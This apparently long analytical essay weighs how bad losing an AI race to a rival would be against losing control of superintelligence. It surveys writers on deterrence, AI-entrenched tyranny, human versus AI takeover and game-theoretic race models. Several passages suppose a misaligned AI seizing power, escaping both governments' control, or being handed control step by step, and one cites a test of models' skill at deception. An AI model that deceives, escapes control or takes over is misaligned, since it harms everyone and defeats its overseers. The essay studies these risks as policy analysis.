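Nobody in the Cold War could give reliable probabilities, so philosophers looked for decision rules that didn't need them. One is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If nuclear war is worse than Soviet rule, and disarming would prevent a war, the maximin choice is to disarm, however likely that makes Soviet rule.

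The American philosopher Gregory Kavka thought this was too cautious. In "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice" (1980), he considered a person who knows which of two disasters is worse and which is more likely, but has no trustworthy figures for how bad or how likely each one is. For such cases he proposed choosing the option with the lowest overall chance of disaster, which he called the disaster avoidance principle. Under this principle, if Soviet domination after disarmament was more likely than war under deterrence, the West should keep its weapons even though war would be worse.

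When there are only three outcomes, choosing the lowest chance of either disaster is the same as choosing the highest chance of a safe win. A government that set L at 0 would make the same choice. In the first section's invented example, conceding had no chance of a safe win and racing had a 35% chance, so a government following Kavka's principle would race. The principle is sensible when the two disasters are about equally bad, or when one is far more likely than the other. Otherwise it can go badly wrong, since following it would mean accepting a 10% risk of extinction to avoid an 11% risk of foreign rule. It therefore can't show that subordination is as bad as extinction, because anyone who applies it to a close case has already assumed that the two are about equally bad.

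Maximin doesn't help much with AI either. Disarming in 1958 would at least have made an all-out nuclear war between the superpowers very unlikely. A state that lets its rival build superintelligence first still faces the worst case, because the rival might lose control of it. Russell's argument for conceding is weaker for AI for the same reason.

### Aschenbrenner's account of the stakes

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a small lead in superintelligence could be decisive and that a state that fell behind might never recover. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed most of the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress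 into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq, and so might a lead of a few months if AI systems improved one another fast enough.

He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the loser. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles on the ground, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile it still managed to launch. The rest of his argument depends on the winner's lead being this decisive, and other writers doubt that any lead would be.

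Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator who won the race could police the population with robots and use loyal AI systems to assess every citizen for dissent, perhaps with near-perfect lie detection. The dictator could also control an army that always obeyed, and so have nothing to fear from coups or uprisings. No past dictatorship was permanent, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove practically every threat that earlier dictators faced. He cites the Chinese Communist Party's repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, its mass surveillance and its threats to take Taiwan by force as evidence of how it might use such power at home and abroad.

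He says he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he wants societies that can experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. He fears a permanent regime because crushing all dissent could also make the ruler's own mistakes permanent. This is the same worry about missed moral progress as in the case for tolerable defeat. It doesn't depend on Western values being correct, and it applies to an American ruler as much as to a Chinese one.

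Aschenbrenner doesn't say that defeat would be as bad as extinction. He admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. He also warns that freedom is fragile, noting that authoritarianism has been by far the most common political system in history. That history is also some reason to doubt that L is near 0. If most people who ever lived were subjects of rulers they couldn't remove, and most of their lives were still worth living, then a lack of freedom alone doesn't make a life worthless.

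Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, he can avoid ranking the two dangers because he thinks one policy would address both. The United States could spend six months of a two-year lead making its systems safe, but he expects that with a two-month lead it would "almost certainly race" through the most dangerous period. So he expects a government in a close race to behave as if L were low, whatever he would advise.

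### How AI could keep a tyranny in power

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines how past tyrannies ended. He calls regimes such as Stalin's and Mao's totalitarian because they tried to remake human nature and control almost all of life. Authoritarian regimes demand much less, and he thinks China became one under Deng Xiaoping.

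Making people miserable doesn't necessarily bring down a totalitarian regime. Caplan points out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, which faced no serious opposition at home. The Soviet Union and China changed because the old ruler died and his successors didn't want to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had, and thirty years later Gorbachev's moderate reforms escaped his control. Caplan thinks the Politburo could have prevented that by considering only hard-liners for the top job.

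Totalitarian leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind them, and they may eventually be strong enough to overthrow it at little risk. Under a totalitarian world government, officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and the regime could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

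An obedient superintelligence could help a ruler with all of these weaknesses. It might speed up the medical research needed to keep him alive. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and Caplan thinks they would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. AI could also remove the need for a successor. In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a regime could give its goals to AI systems that don't age. It could store many copies of those systems, compare them to detect errors and restore an earlier version if one began to drift. If an instruction proved ambiguous centuries later, the regime could consult a preserved AI that understood what its founders had meant.

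Dictators are also vulnerable because their soldiers and police can refuse orders. In August 1991, a KGB commando unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the hard-liners' coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. Machines that obeyed only the ruler would have stormed it. The same is largely true of the clerks who keep a government running.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance of ordinary citizens would add much, since later Soviet leaders kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the Party, and Caplan suggested that brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose them. The lie detection that Aschenbrenner expects could also expose them, and a ruler with capable AI could replace most of the officials whose loyalty he doubted.

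The remaining threat to a dictatorship would be rivals abroad. A decisive strategic advantage would let the winner disarm or control them, leaving no free country for a disillusioned official to envy. Winning an AI race would therefore matter more to a regime's survival than merely having AI. A dictatorship that used the same technology at home but had to compete with freer countries could still be defeated by them, and its people could still compare their lives with those abroad.

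Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if the world's main economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years and perhaps much longer. They claim that this is technically feasible, but don't predict that anyone will do it. They also assume that people have learned to make AI reliably pursue chosen goals. A safe loss requires that too, but only for the years it takes to win a race. Keeping an AI's successors faithful for a million years, with nobody outside able to correct them, would require far better methods.

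Even if a regime could lock itself in, its leaders might not want to. A politburo whose members fear one another might refuse to build an army that any one of them could capture. A ruler might come to regret his early decrees, or leave power to children who find them embarrassing, and the lock-in technology would preserve only what he or they had instructed it to. Rulers who expect to live forever would have a very long time to change their minds. But a ruler who foresaw this might use the technology to stop himself from softening, as a hard-line Politburo would have done if it had foreseen what Gorbachev would do.

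Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He would have lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and even if it fell to one, he would have raised it only to 25%. These are one economist's guesses from 2008, and he doubted any country could monopolise a breakthrough in AI long enough to subjugate the rest. Someone who thinks a lead in AI would be decisive should probably go higher than 5%.

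### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for a desirable future. His 2002 paper on these risks gives a repressive global regime as one example. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), likewise counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. Both writers include such outcomes because humanity would permanently lose nearly everything it might have achieved.

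Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential catastrophe don't imply that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. They set a minimum for how much has to be lost, and outcomes that pass it can still differ a great deal. Suppose a safe win would achieve half of what humanity is capable of and a permanent tyranny would achieve 5%. Both the tyranny and extinction would count as existential catastrophes, but L would be 0.1. The definitions also cover futures much worse than extinction.

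Someone who cares mainly about the very long run can therefore put L near 0 even if the tyranny's subjects would be healthy and content. People who care mainly about those alive now have little reason to agree. If they and their children would live decently under the regime, losing a greater civilisation in the far future gives them no reason to prefer death.

Caplan also argues that totalitarianism makes other disasters more likely, which is another reason to rank it lower. Subordinates are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A winner that governed like this might later blunder into extinction. If L would otherwise be 0.5, a 20% chance of that happening before people had enjoyed much of the future would reduce it to about 0.4. Caplan adds that totalitarian states can be very good at dealing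 with dangers they take seriously, and an AI that gave honest advice might end the habit of hiding bad news.

### Cruel humans and indifferent machines

Subordination would be worse than extinction only if the winner made life worse than no life at all. A human ruler is more likely than an uncontrolled AI to keep people alive, but that doesn't help them if he enjoys their pain or wants revenge. Caplan quotes the passage in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in which Orwell's torturer promises a world built on hatred, and suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that people with strongly sadistic, psychopathic or narcissistic traits are especially likely to seek power, and that such a leader could cause enormous suffering with advanced technology.

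Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks that rule by a person or small group that used AI to seize the world could plausibly be worse than rule by the AI itself. He argues that the average person falls far short of human moral standards, while the AI models of the time were kinder, more patient, more honest and less selfish. Forethought's summary of the paper adds, as a reason for doubt, that developers will train future systems more for economically useful work and proportionately less to be helpful, honest and harmless, which could make them less nice. Davidson describes the paper as a rough research note in which he has less confidence than usual.

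Assuming that a takeover has happened changes the comparison, because only some people and some AIs would attempt one. The forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* includes the objection that AI values are much more uncertain than human ones, so the AIs that took over might be far worse than the average AI.

Suppose, for example, that everyone's values are scored, with higher scores for better values. Human and AI scores both follow bell curves. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, so AIs have better values on average. But if only those scoring below −1 would seize the world, the humans who did so would average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8. A different cutoff or a smaller spread in AI scores could reverse the result, and we have no good way to measure either.

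A commenter on the forum post *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering, had often discussed which takeover would be worse. He and others had concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. He also complained that readers were treating the "might" in the title as a "will".

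Davidson's comparison affects L because the scale gives loss of control a value of 0, whatever loss of control turns out to be like. If an uncontrolled AI would probably be kind and leave people alone, L could be low or negative even if life under the rival were quite good. A government that wants to treat subordination as no better than loss of control can therefore argue either that the rival would be terrible or that the AI would be decent. The second argument does not show that subordination is as bad as extinction.

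A state winning a race also differs from a single person seizing the world. Davidson starts with a randomly selected human, while the Chinese leadership is a known group with a record. The Party has treated some people with terrible cruelty, but it has also governed more than a billion others whose lives are plainly better than not existing. If the winner's government stayed in charge, its record would probably be a better guide to life after defeat than the behavior of the average dictator or psychopath. One man's character would matter much more if he used the victory to escape all restraint from his colleagues.

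### What "as bad" and "worse" require

How bad the regime is and how long it lasts both matter, and a simple formula keeps them apart. Let a year of life under the winner be worth u, where a year after a safe win is worth 1 and a year with nobody alive is worth 0. Suppose the regime lasts T years, after which people live as well as they would have after a safe win, and that someone cares equally about each of the next H years. Then, with extinction at the bottom of the scale,

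L = 1 − (1 − u) × T / H.

For a person who looks 1,000 years ahead, this gives the following values of L.

| Life under the regime | Regime lasts 50 years | 500 years | All 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as good as after a safe win (u = 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| No better than no life (u = 0) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 |
| As bad as a good life is good (u = −1) | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |

A hellish regime that collapses after 50 years still leaves L at 0.9, because humanity has 950 good years afterwards. Russell was right about this, at least for anyone who gives later generations equal weight. But such a regime can last for the rest of its subjects' lives, and for someone who cares only about those 50 years, L would equal u because they would see no recovery.

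Subordination is as bad as extinction only if the regime lasts about as long as the period the evaluator cares about, and life under it is worth close to nothing. On Jaspers's view of total rule, life under such a regime meets the second condition. Someone concerned with the very long run could instead argue that even a pleasant life under the regime is worth close to nothing compared with the far better future a safe win would have brought. This argument also requires some confidence that the home side wouldn't waste that future itself.

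Making a regime last longer never pushes L below u, so permanence alone can't make subordination worse than extinction. Life under the regime would also have to be worse than nothing on average, which in practice means deliberate cruelty or appalling neglect on a scale that outweighs all the bearable lives. Even then, the regime would have to last long enough. At u = −1, it would have to last more than half the period that the valuer cares about.

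A government doesn't have to be sure of any of this for it to matter. Suppose it expects a 25% chance of permanent hell after a defeat, borrowing Caplan's figure for a world with one government, and a 75% chance of a life worth 0.6. If hell is worth −1, L is 0.2. If hell is worth −1.8, L falls to 0. A small risk of something sufficiently terrible can therefore dominate the valuation, but L then depends almost entirely on how likely hell is and how bad it would be, and nobody knows how to estimate either.

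Most of the evidence about AI and tyranny concerns how long a regime could last, not how it would treat people. Some of the technologies that would help it last could also make it less brutal. Caplan suggests that a regime that used drugs or genetic engineering to make people docile would have little need for terror, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*. Its subjects might be content, and whether their lives would be better than extinction depends on how much one values contentment without freedom.

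## The case that the choice is wrongly posed

Several writers dispute the view of racing presented so far, that it accepts more risk of losing control in return for less risk of living under the rival. They argue that a race could cause war and tyranny as well as loss of control, that it might even help the rival, and that people who fear losing rarely say what the winner would do to them.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

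Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions they find in the case for an American race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a race to go very badly, though they don't defend either one.

War is the earliest danger. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it undermines that power's nuclear deterrent, so China and Russia would have good reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. They might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the United States wouldn't risk its own cities to avenge a limited strike.

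Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons rivals might not attack an American superintelligence project. The rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and America would have no need to. America might hide its project, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or the rivals might think their own chance of winning was too good to risk a war, in which case the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Better security doesn't help much either, because a rival that can't steal the trained model has more reason to attack. If spies can steal it, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American project speeds up the rival's.

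A decisive advantage also makes loss of control more dangerous and more likely. An AI that could defeat every other military could also defeat its owner's. Such a lead would probably require a very fast jump in ability, because rivals could match or disrupt slower progress. A fast jump leaves little time to find out whether methods that controlled a weaker system still work on a much stronger one.

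A state that avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence might still lose its democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need to put constitutional principles above its operator's instructions, just as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Working out those principles takes time and public scrutiny, which a fast, secret project doesn't allow. If no effective limits are possible, the best outcome they foresee is enlightened despotism.

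They describe war, loss of control and the concentration of power as successive barriers to victory. If a racing state had, hypothetically, an 80% chance of getting past each barrier, it would have about a 51% chance of getting past all three. A government that considered only loss of control would put its chance of a safe win at 80%.

The argument poses a problem for anyone who wants a state to stop alone, because a more decisive advantage makes both racing and losing worse. Katzke and Futerman recognize this in their example of the United States building superintelligence despite a 10% risk of catastrophe, and they argue that states should stop together.

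### Dangers that remain when the AI obeys

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*, with a longer list of dangers. They count a state as racing when the aim of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) drives most of what it does about advanced AI.

They describe five possible catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned AI could seize power, or a malevolent group could use an obedient one to do so. A state could start a war to stop a rival's project. A series of disruptions could weaken institutions until they collapsed. And people could hand one decision after another to obedient AI systems, each time for a sensible competitive reason, until humans no longer ran anything important.

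Alignment research directly addresses only misaligned AI. A gradual handover of control is especially hard to fit into the comparison between losing the race and uncontrolled superintelligence, because it could follow either a safe win or a safe loss. A misaligned system could also appear several generations after the one that won the race. A safe outcome to the race therefore guarantees little about the decades afterwards.

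Supporters of racing often reply that safety researchers need powerful AI, both to study and to help with their work, so slower progress would slow them down too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant some of this but argue that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. Tests showing that the next model is unsafe are also of little use if the laboratory is under too much competitive pressure to stop. And faster AI wouldn't do much to speed up treaties, legislation or public debate.

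They illustrate their case with a table of payoffs that begins as a prisoner's dilemma and ends as a stag hunt. After they account for the dangers of a race and the doubts about a decisive lead, a state that trusted its rival would score 3 whether it raced or held back. Restraint scores higher only when they add the benefits of cooperation, which raise its score to 5. They could have made restraint the better choice before adding those benefits by lowering the lone racer's score to reflect the risk of catastrophe, as Katzke and Futerman do.

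According to a footnote, extinction might be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, but the numbers don't include this difference. If they did, a mutual race might score worse than letting the rival win.

### Four claims behind a race

In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz, a writer at Convergence Analysis, the research organisation where Katzke also worked, divides the case for racing into four theses:

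- It is possible to build an AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good if the United States were the first to have that advantage.
- The United States can build such an AI in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to build it is America's best way to make its values prevail, even after rivals and allies react.

He thinks people usually argue about the last of these and take the others for granted. But someone could believe that superintelligence is possible and that American hegemony would be benign, and still oppose a race because it would provoke China into starting a programme it would not otherwise have started. The United States could also end the race stronger than China but worse off than if nobody had raced.

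The value a government puts on losing, L, matters mainly to the second thesis and can't settle the fourth. A government that sets L at 0 has every reason to race against a rival that is certain to build superintelligence, but a value of 0 gives it no reason to provoke a rival that isn't trying to build it.

### What losing would mean

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery collects warnings about a Chinese victory from Senator Ted Cruz, the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others, and finds that they shift between different fears. One is that China might overthrow or control the American government, perhaps while dominating the world. Another is that it might become so rich and admired that other countries would copy its institutions instead of America's. A third is that the Communist Party might become so secure at home that nobody could overthrow it.

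These defeats would affect an American family very differently. Conquest could be anything from tolerable to worse than death, depending on the conqueror. If the country lost prestige, it would probably also lose some allies, markets and pride. Britain lost an empire and its place among the leading powers after 1945, but most British people became much richer over the same decades. A Communist Party that was safe from overthrow would do the family very little harm. The losers would be people in China who might otherwise have had a freer government, and any Americans who had hoped to bring the Party down.

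L for the family therefore depends mostly on how likely conquest is. Suppose, using invented values, that conquest is worth 0.3 and either of the other defeats 0.95. If a Chinese victory carried a 10% chance of conquest, L would be about 0.89. At a 50% chance, L would be about 0.63, low enough to make racing slightly better in the first section's example.

Panickssery thinks that most of the warnings suggest a fear of conquest by China and that this fear has little basis. By his figures, China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and spends 1.7% of its output on its military, while the United States has more than 700 foreign bases and spends 3.4%. China has also compromised on most of its land borders and promises never to use nuclear weapons first, although Katzke and Futerman point out that its recent nuclear build-up has raised doubts about that promise.

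Panickssery goes too far when he says that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border or tried covertly to overthrow a foreign government. The Mongol-ruled Yuan dynasty sent fleets against Japan and Java in the thirteenth century, and Mao's government armed communist rebels in Burma. Neither is much evidence of a plan to rule America. But Panickssery himself raises a better objection, which is that a European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army, and within decades Americans were helping to replace European governments and break up European empires. One of his readers adds that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence could take over the world while giving up almost nothing, and "obviously they would do so".

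The United States has often helped to overthrow foreign governments, and some Americans hope that AI will help democracy spread to China. A Party leader who expects defeat to end the regime therefore has better evidence than an American president who expects defeat to bring Chinese rule. This is a reason to think the Party's L is lower than the American government's.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

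A country would probably need a very large lead in AI to conquer a great power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of AI, where a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but perhaps not one at level 29. Getting that far ahead would be hard, because rivals could steal the leader's models, train their own on its outputs or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security in 2025 at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where the top level can withstand a determined operation by a leading state. An intelligence explosion might still open a wide gap quickly, but if the leader lost control of its AI, no country would have the advantage.

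The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would protect even a country that had fallen far behind in AI. He makes the case in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House. To conquer a nuclear power safely, the winner of the race would have to destroy all of that country's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

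A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores of weapons at the same moment, using a plan that nobody could rehearse. If there were 100 launchers and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. A missile shield would not stop the loser of the race from smuggling a bomb into a city along drug-trafficking routes, or sending one into a harbour by underwater drone. Russia has developed a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

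Fearon points out that the United States, China and South Korea all have far larger economies than North Korea, yet none of them can safely invade it, and the United States has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. He concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let a country seize much territory from a nuclear-armed one. Aschenbrenner expects drones, sensors and mass-produced interceptors to defeat a nuclear arsenal, but Fearon expects the nuclear-armed country to respond with decoys, better-hidden weapons and control systems cut off from outside networks.

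Fearon's argument is convincing for AI that improves existing weapons and intelligence-gathering, but it is harder to apply to a superintelligence whose abilities nobody can describe in advance. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, although he thinks mass mind control is fanciful.

Nuclear weapons would also protect some interests better than others. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. If its survival was at stake, a loser of the AI race that cared more about this than the winner did could outbid the winner, but it might have to give way over trade, distant allies or a disputed island. L might therefore be fairly high for the United States or China. Countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally would lack this protection.

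Mateusz doubts that superior power is enough to remake another country, citing the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These cases are less comforting to a potential loser than he suggests, because a conqueror can ruin a country even if it fails to get what it wanted. American forces and their allies drove the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq from their capitals within weeks, and the years of war that followed were terrible for the people living there.

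He argues more convincingly that an AI might be able to cripple civilisation without being able to give one country reliable control of the others. Countries that raced would then run much of the risk for a smaller gain. He also asks what the United States would do with a temporary lead that fell short of dominance. It did not bomb Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s to keep either from catching up, and a nuclear-armed China would be an even less inviting target than North Korea was then.

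Doubts about a decisive lead don't remove the danger of war, because leaders act on what they believe. In another chapter of the RAND volume, Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack a rival's AI programme because it wrongly expected the rival to become unstoppable. He also argues that Beijing might leave the American programme alone if it expected to copy American advances and make better use of them, since an attack would destroy the research it hoped to exploit.

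Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when each side must guess what the other can do, so she suggests a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage expects competition to make companies and governments cut corners, as he says companies already do. Kreps may be right about uncertainty, but competitors have strong reasons to hide their progress, so a race is more likely to be fast than transparent.

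### Whose AI would stay under control

A state that lets its rival build superintelligence first also has to consider how well the rival would control it. People usually assume that the Americans would be more careful than the Chinese. The argument for the opposite view is that the Chinese Communist Party is obsessed with staying in power, so it would see an AI that could act on its own as a threat to its rule, just as it would an independent army. On this view, the same motive that makes people distrust the Party would also lead it to look for a rogue AI.

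Supporters of this view point out that Beijing has sometimes put other goals ahead of AI progress. China has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had cleared for sale, to favour its own chipmakers. It has publicised court rulings that protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $12 billion in China and $286 billion in the United States, and even a high estimate of Chinese government spending adds only $56 billion. American companies, meanwhile, ignored a 2023 call for a six-month pause, and in early 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate.

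Most of this shows that the Party will slow AI for the sake of industry or social order, not that it is watching for a rogue system. A government that refuses foreign chips may expect a long race and want to win it with its own chips. The Party does seem to want officials inside agencies and companies to watch for such a system, but those officials might hide bad news to avoid blame, as Soviet officials did over Chernobyl. An engineer who warned the public might go to prison, so a warning would help only if it reached someone senior who wanted to hear it. Chinese laboratories also appear to put less effort into safety than American ones.

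Some critics fear that training models to repeat official falsehoods will make them better at deceiving people, but there isn't much evidence for this yet. In one test using a game with hidden roles, the older Chinese models were worse at deception than Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, though this is weak evidence about newer ones. In any case, a sufficiently capable rogue AI might escape the control of both governments.

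In the forum discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, one commenter attributes "maybe" two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to a higher risk of takeover by a misaligned AI and three-fifths to a worse far future if no such takeover happens. The commenter adds that China is more likely to win if the race is close, and that a close race is more dangerous whoever wins. Some of the two-fifths may therefore reflect the closeness of the race rather than how carefully Chinese laboratories work.

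The split doesn't determine how bad that commenter thinks a safe loss would be. Suppose that an American victory carried a 30% risk of loss of control and a Chinese one 40%. On the 0-to-1 scale, the extra risk would lower the expected value by 0.1, and the worse future would have to lower it by another 0.15 to fit the split, which makes L 0.75. If the risk under China were 50%, the same split would make L only 0.4.

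Other participants think American openness is a safety measure in itself. A free press, courts and voters might expose a reckless project, whereas the Chinese Communist Party suppressed information about the origins of COVID. Another participant thinks the main benefit of an American lead is that Washington could use some of it to work on safety without Beijing's agreement, but says this ranking of the benefits might change within six months. One participant also doubts that anyone is choosing between an American AGI and a Chinese one. A realistic policy might instead determine whether China reaches AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve.

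### If the rival will build it anyway

Supporters of racing reply to most of these arguments that if China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, most of the dangers will come anyway, and American restraint will only affect who wins. The United States would then still face the choice between subordination and loss of control.

Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a trust dilemma, so they have to accept that each side should race if it is sure the other will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do about a rival that is certain to race, but they deny that any rival is certain to. An American crash programme might convince Beijing that it needed one too, while a treaty with inspections, or perhaps a threat of sabotage, might persuade it to stop.

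In July 2025 they argued that no race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing fairly little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many of their best models for anyone to download. In early 2025, Mateusz found little sign that Beijing was seeking world domination through AI. Those conclusions were reasonable at the time, but a government has to judge its rival by what the rival is doing now.

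How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on how bad losing would be. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, holding back is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will too. The threshold is that low because they give a state that holds back alone a score of 0, only one point less than it would get in a mutual race. If that score were −10, the required chance would be about 58%. So even the argument that the choice is wrongly posed depends on a judgment about how bad it would be to lose.

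The racers' reply also leaves out that a rival can take more care when nobody is racing it, as in the first section's example. American restraint could therefore make loss of control less likely even if China carried on, provided that Beijing took that extra care and had no other competitor close behind.

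## How the cost of losing changes the choice between racing and holding back

Mathematical models of a technology race have to put a value on losing, so they show fairly precisely where the cost of losing makes a difference. Four such models apply to a race to powerful AI. In the earliest, a higher cost of losing makes every competitor less careful. In two later ones, it can also make a mutual pause impossible to keep. In the most recent, it can't do that, but it changes how sure each side must be of the other before a pause makes sense.

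A pause is stable if neither side could do better by breaking it alone. Game theorists call a set of choices with this property a Nash equilibrium.

### Enmity and carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in AI & Society in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a care level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a care level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that hits everyone.

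Armstrong and colleagues value a team's own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". Enmity is therefore the same as the cost of losing, and L is 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They mention that enmity could go above 1, for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave that case aside.

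Suppose a team takes slightly less care. If it wins, a disaster is slightly more likely. But the team is also slightly more likely to win, and this matters more to it the higher the enmity is. In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues think is close to the real situation because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking. With n teams, the two effects balance at a care level of

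μ / (en),

and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that. If μ is at least en, every team takes complete care.

The other two versions let each team know its own capability, or everyone's. With two teams and μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | L | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
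| 0.75 | 0.25 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

The sizes depend on the choice of μ, but risk falls as enmity falls in every column. It falls least when each team knows only its own capability. A team that knows it is weak expects to lose unless it takes risks, and it keeps taking them even when losing is only moderately bad. With more competitors, risk also stays higher when losing is only mildly bad. With five teams in the simplest version, an enmity of 0.5 leaves a 60% chance of disaster, and enmity has to fall to 0.2 before the risk disappears.

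In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) adapt the idea to two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. Each can use the technology now or wait to understand it better. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e below 1, so L is again 1 − e. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in their model, and it is most dangerous in a state that is behind but still capable enough to win by gambling. They compare such a state to a runner who is slightly behind near the finish and can win only by cutting a corner. A runner level with the leader has less reason to cheat, and one far behind gives up.

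In one of the draft's examples, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. Both states always use the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above 17% the laggard may hold off, and above 20% the leader may too. When losing is 60% as bad, only a higher risk deters them. Another of the draft's results is awkward for safety researchers, because making the technology somewhat safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have waited. This is more likely when enmity is low, since at high enmity they would have used it anyway.

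Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) present the published model closest to this draft in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They distinguish two causes of enmity: two states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that any state would be in danger without it. They doubt that a state would cut many corners to beat even a bitter rival to a slightly better fighter jet. They also presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the first atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany.

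Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, so the stronger competitor doesn't always win. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance almost guarantees a win. In a very decisive race, the risk can reach its maximum while enmity is still low. Making defeat somewhat less painful might then reduce the risk very little, because each side can greatly improve its chances of winning by sacrificing a little safety.

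In another version of the model, the eventual loser also runs dangerous tests during the race. Each state then benefits less from its own care, so it takes less. The simplest case again has two states, μ set to 1 and performance fully deciding the winner. If the winner's and loser's care count equally towards safety, the risk rises from 50% to 75% at an enmity of 1, and from zero to 25% at an enmity of 0.5.

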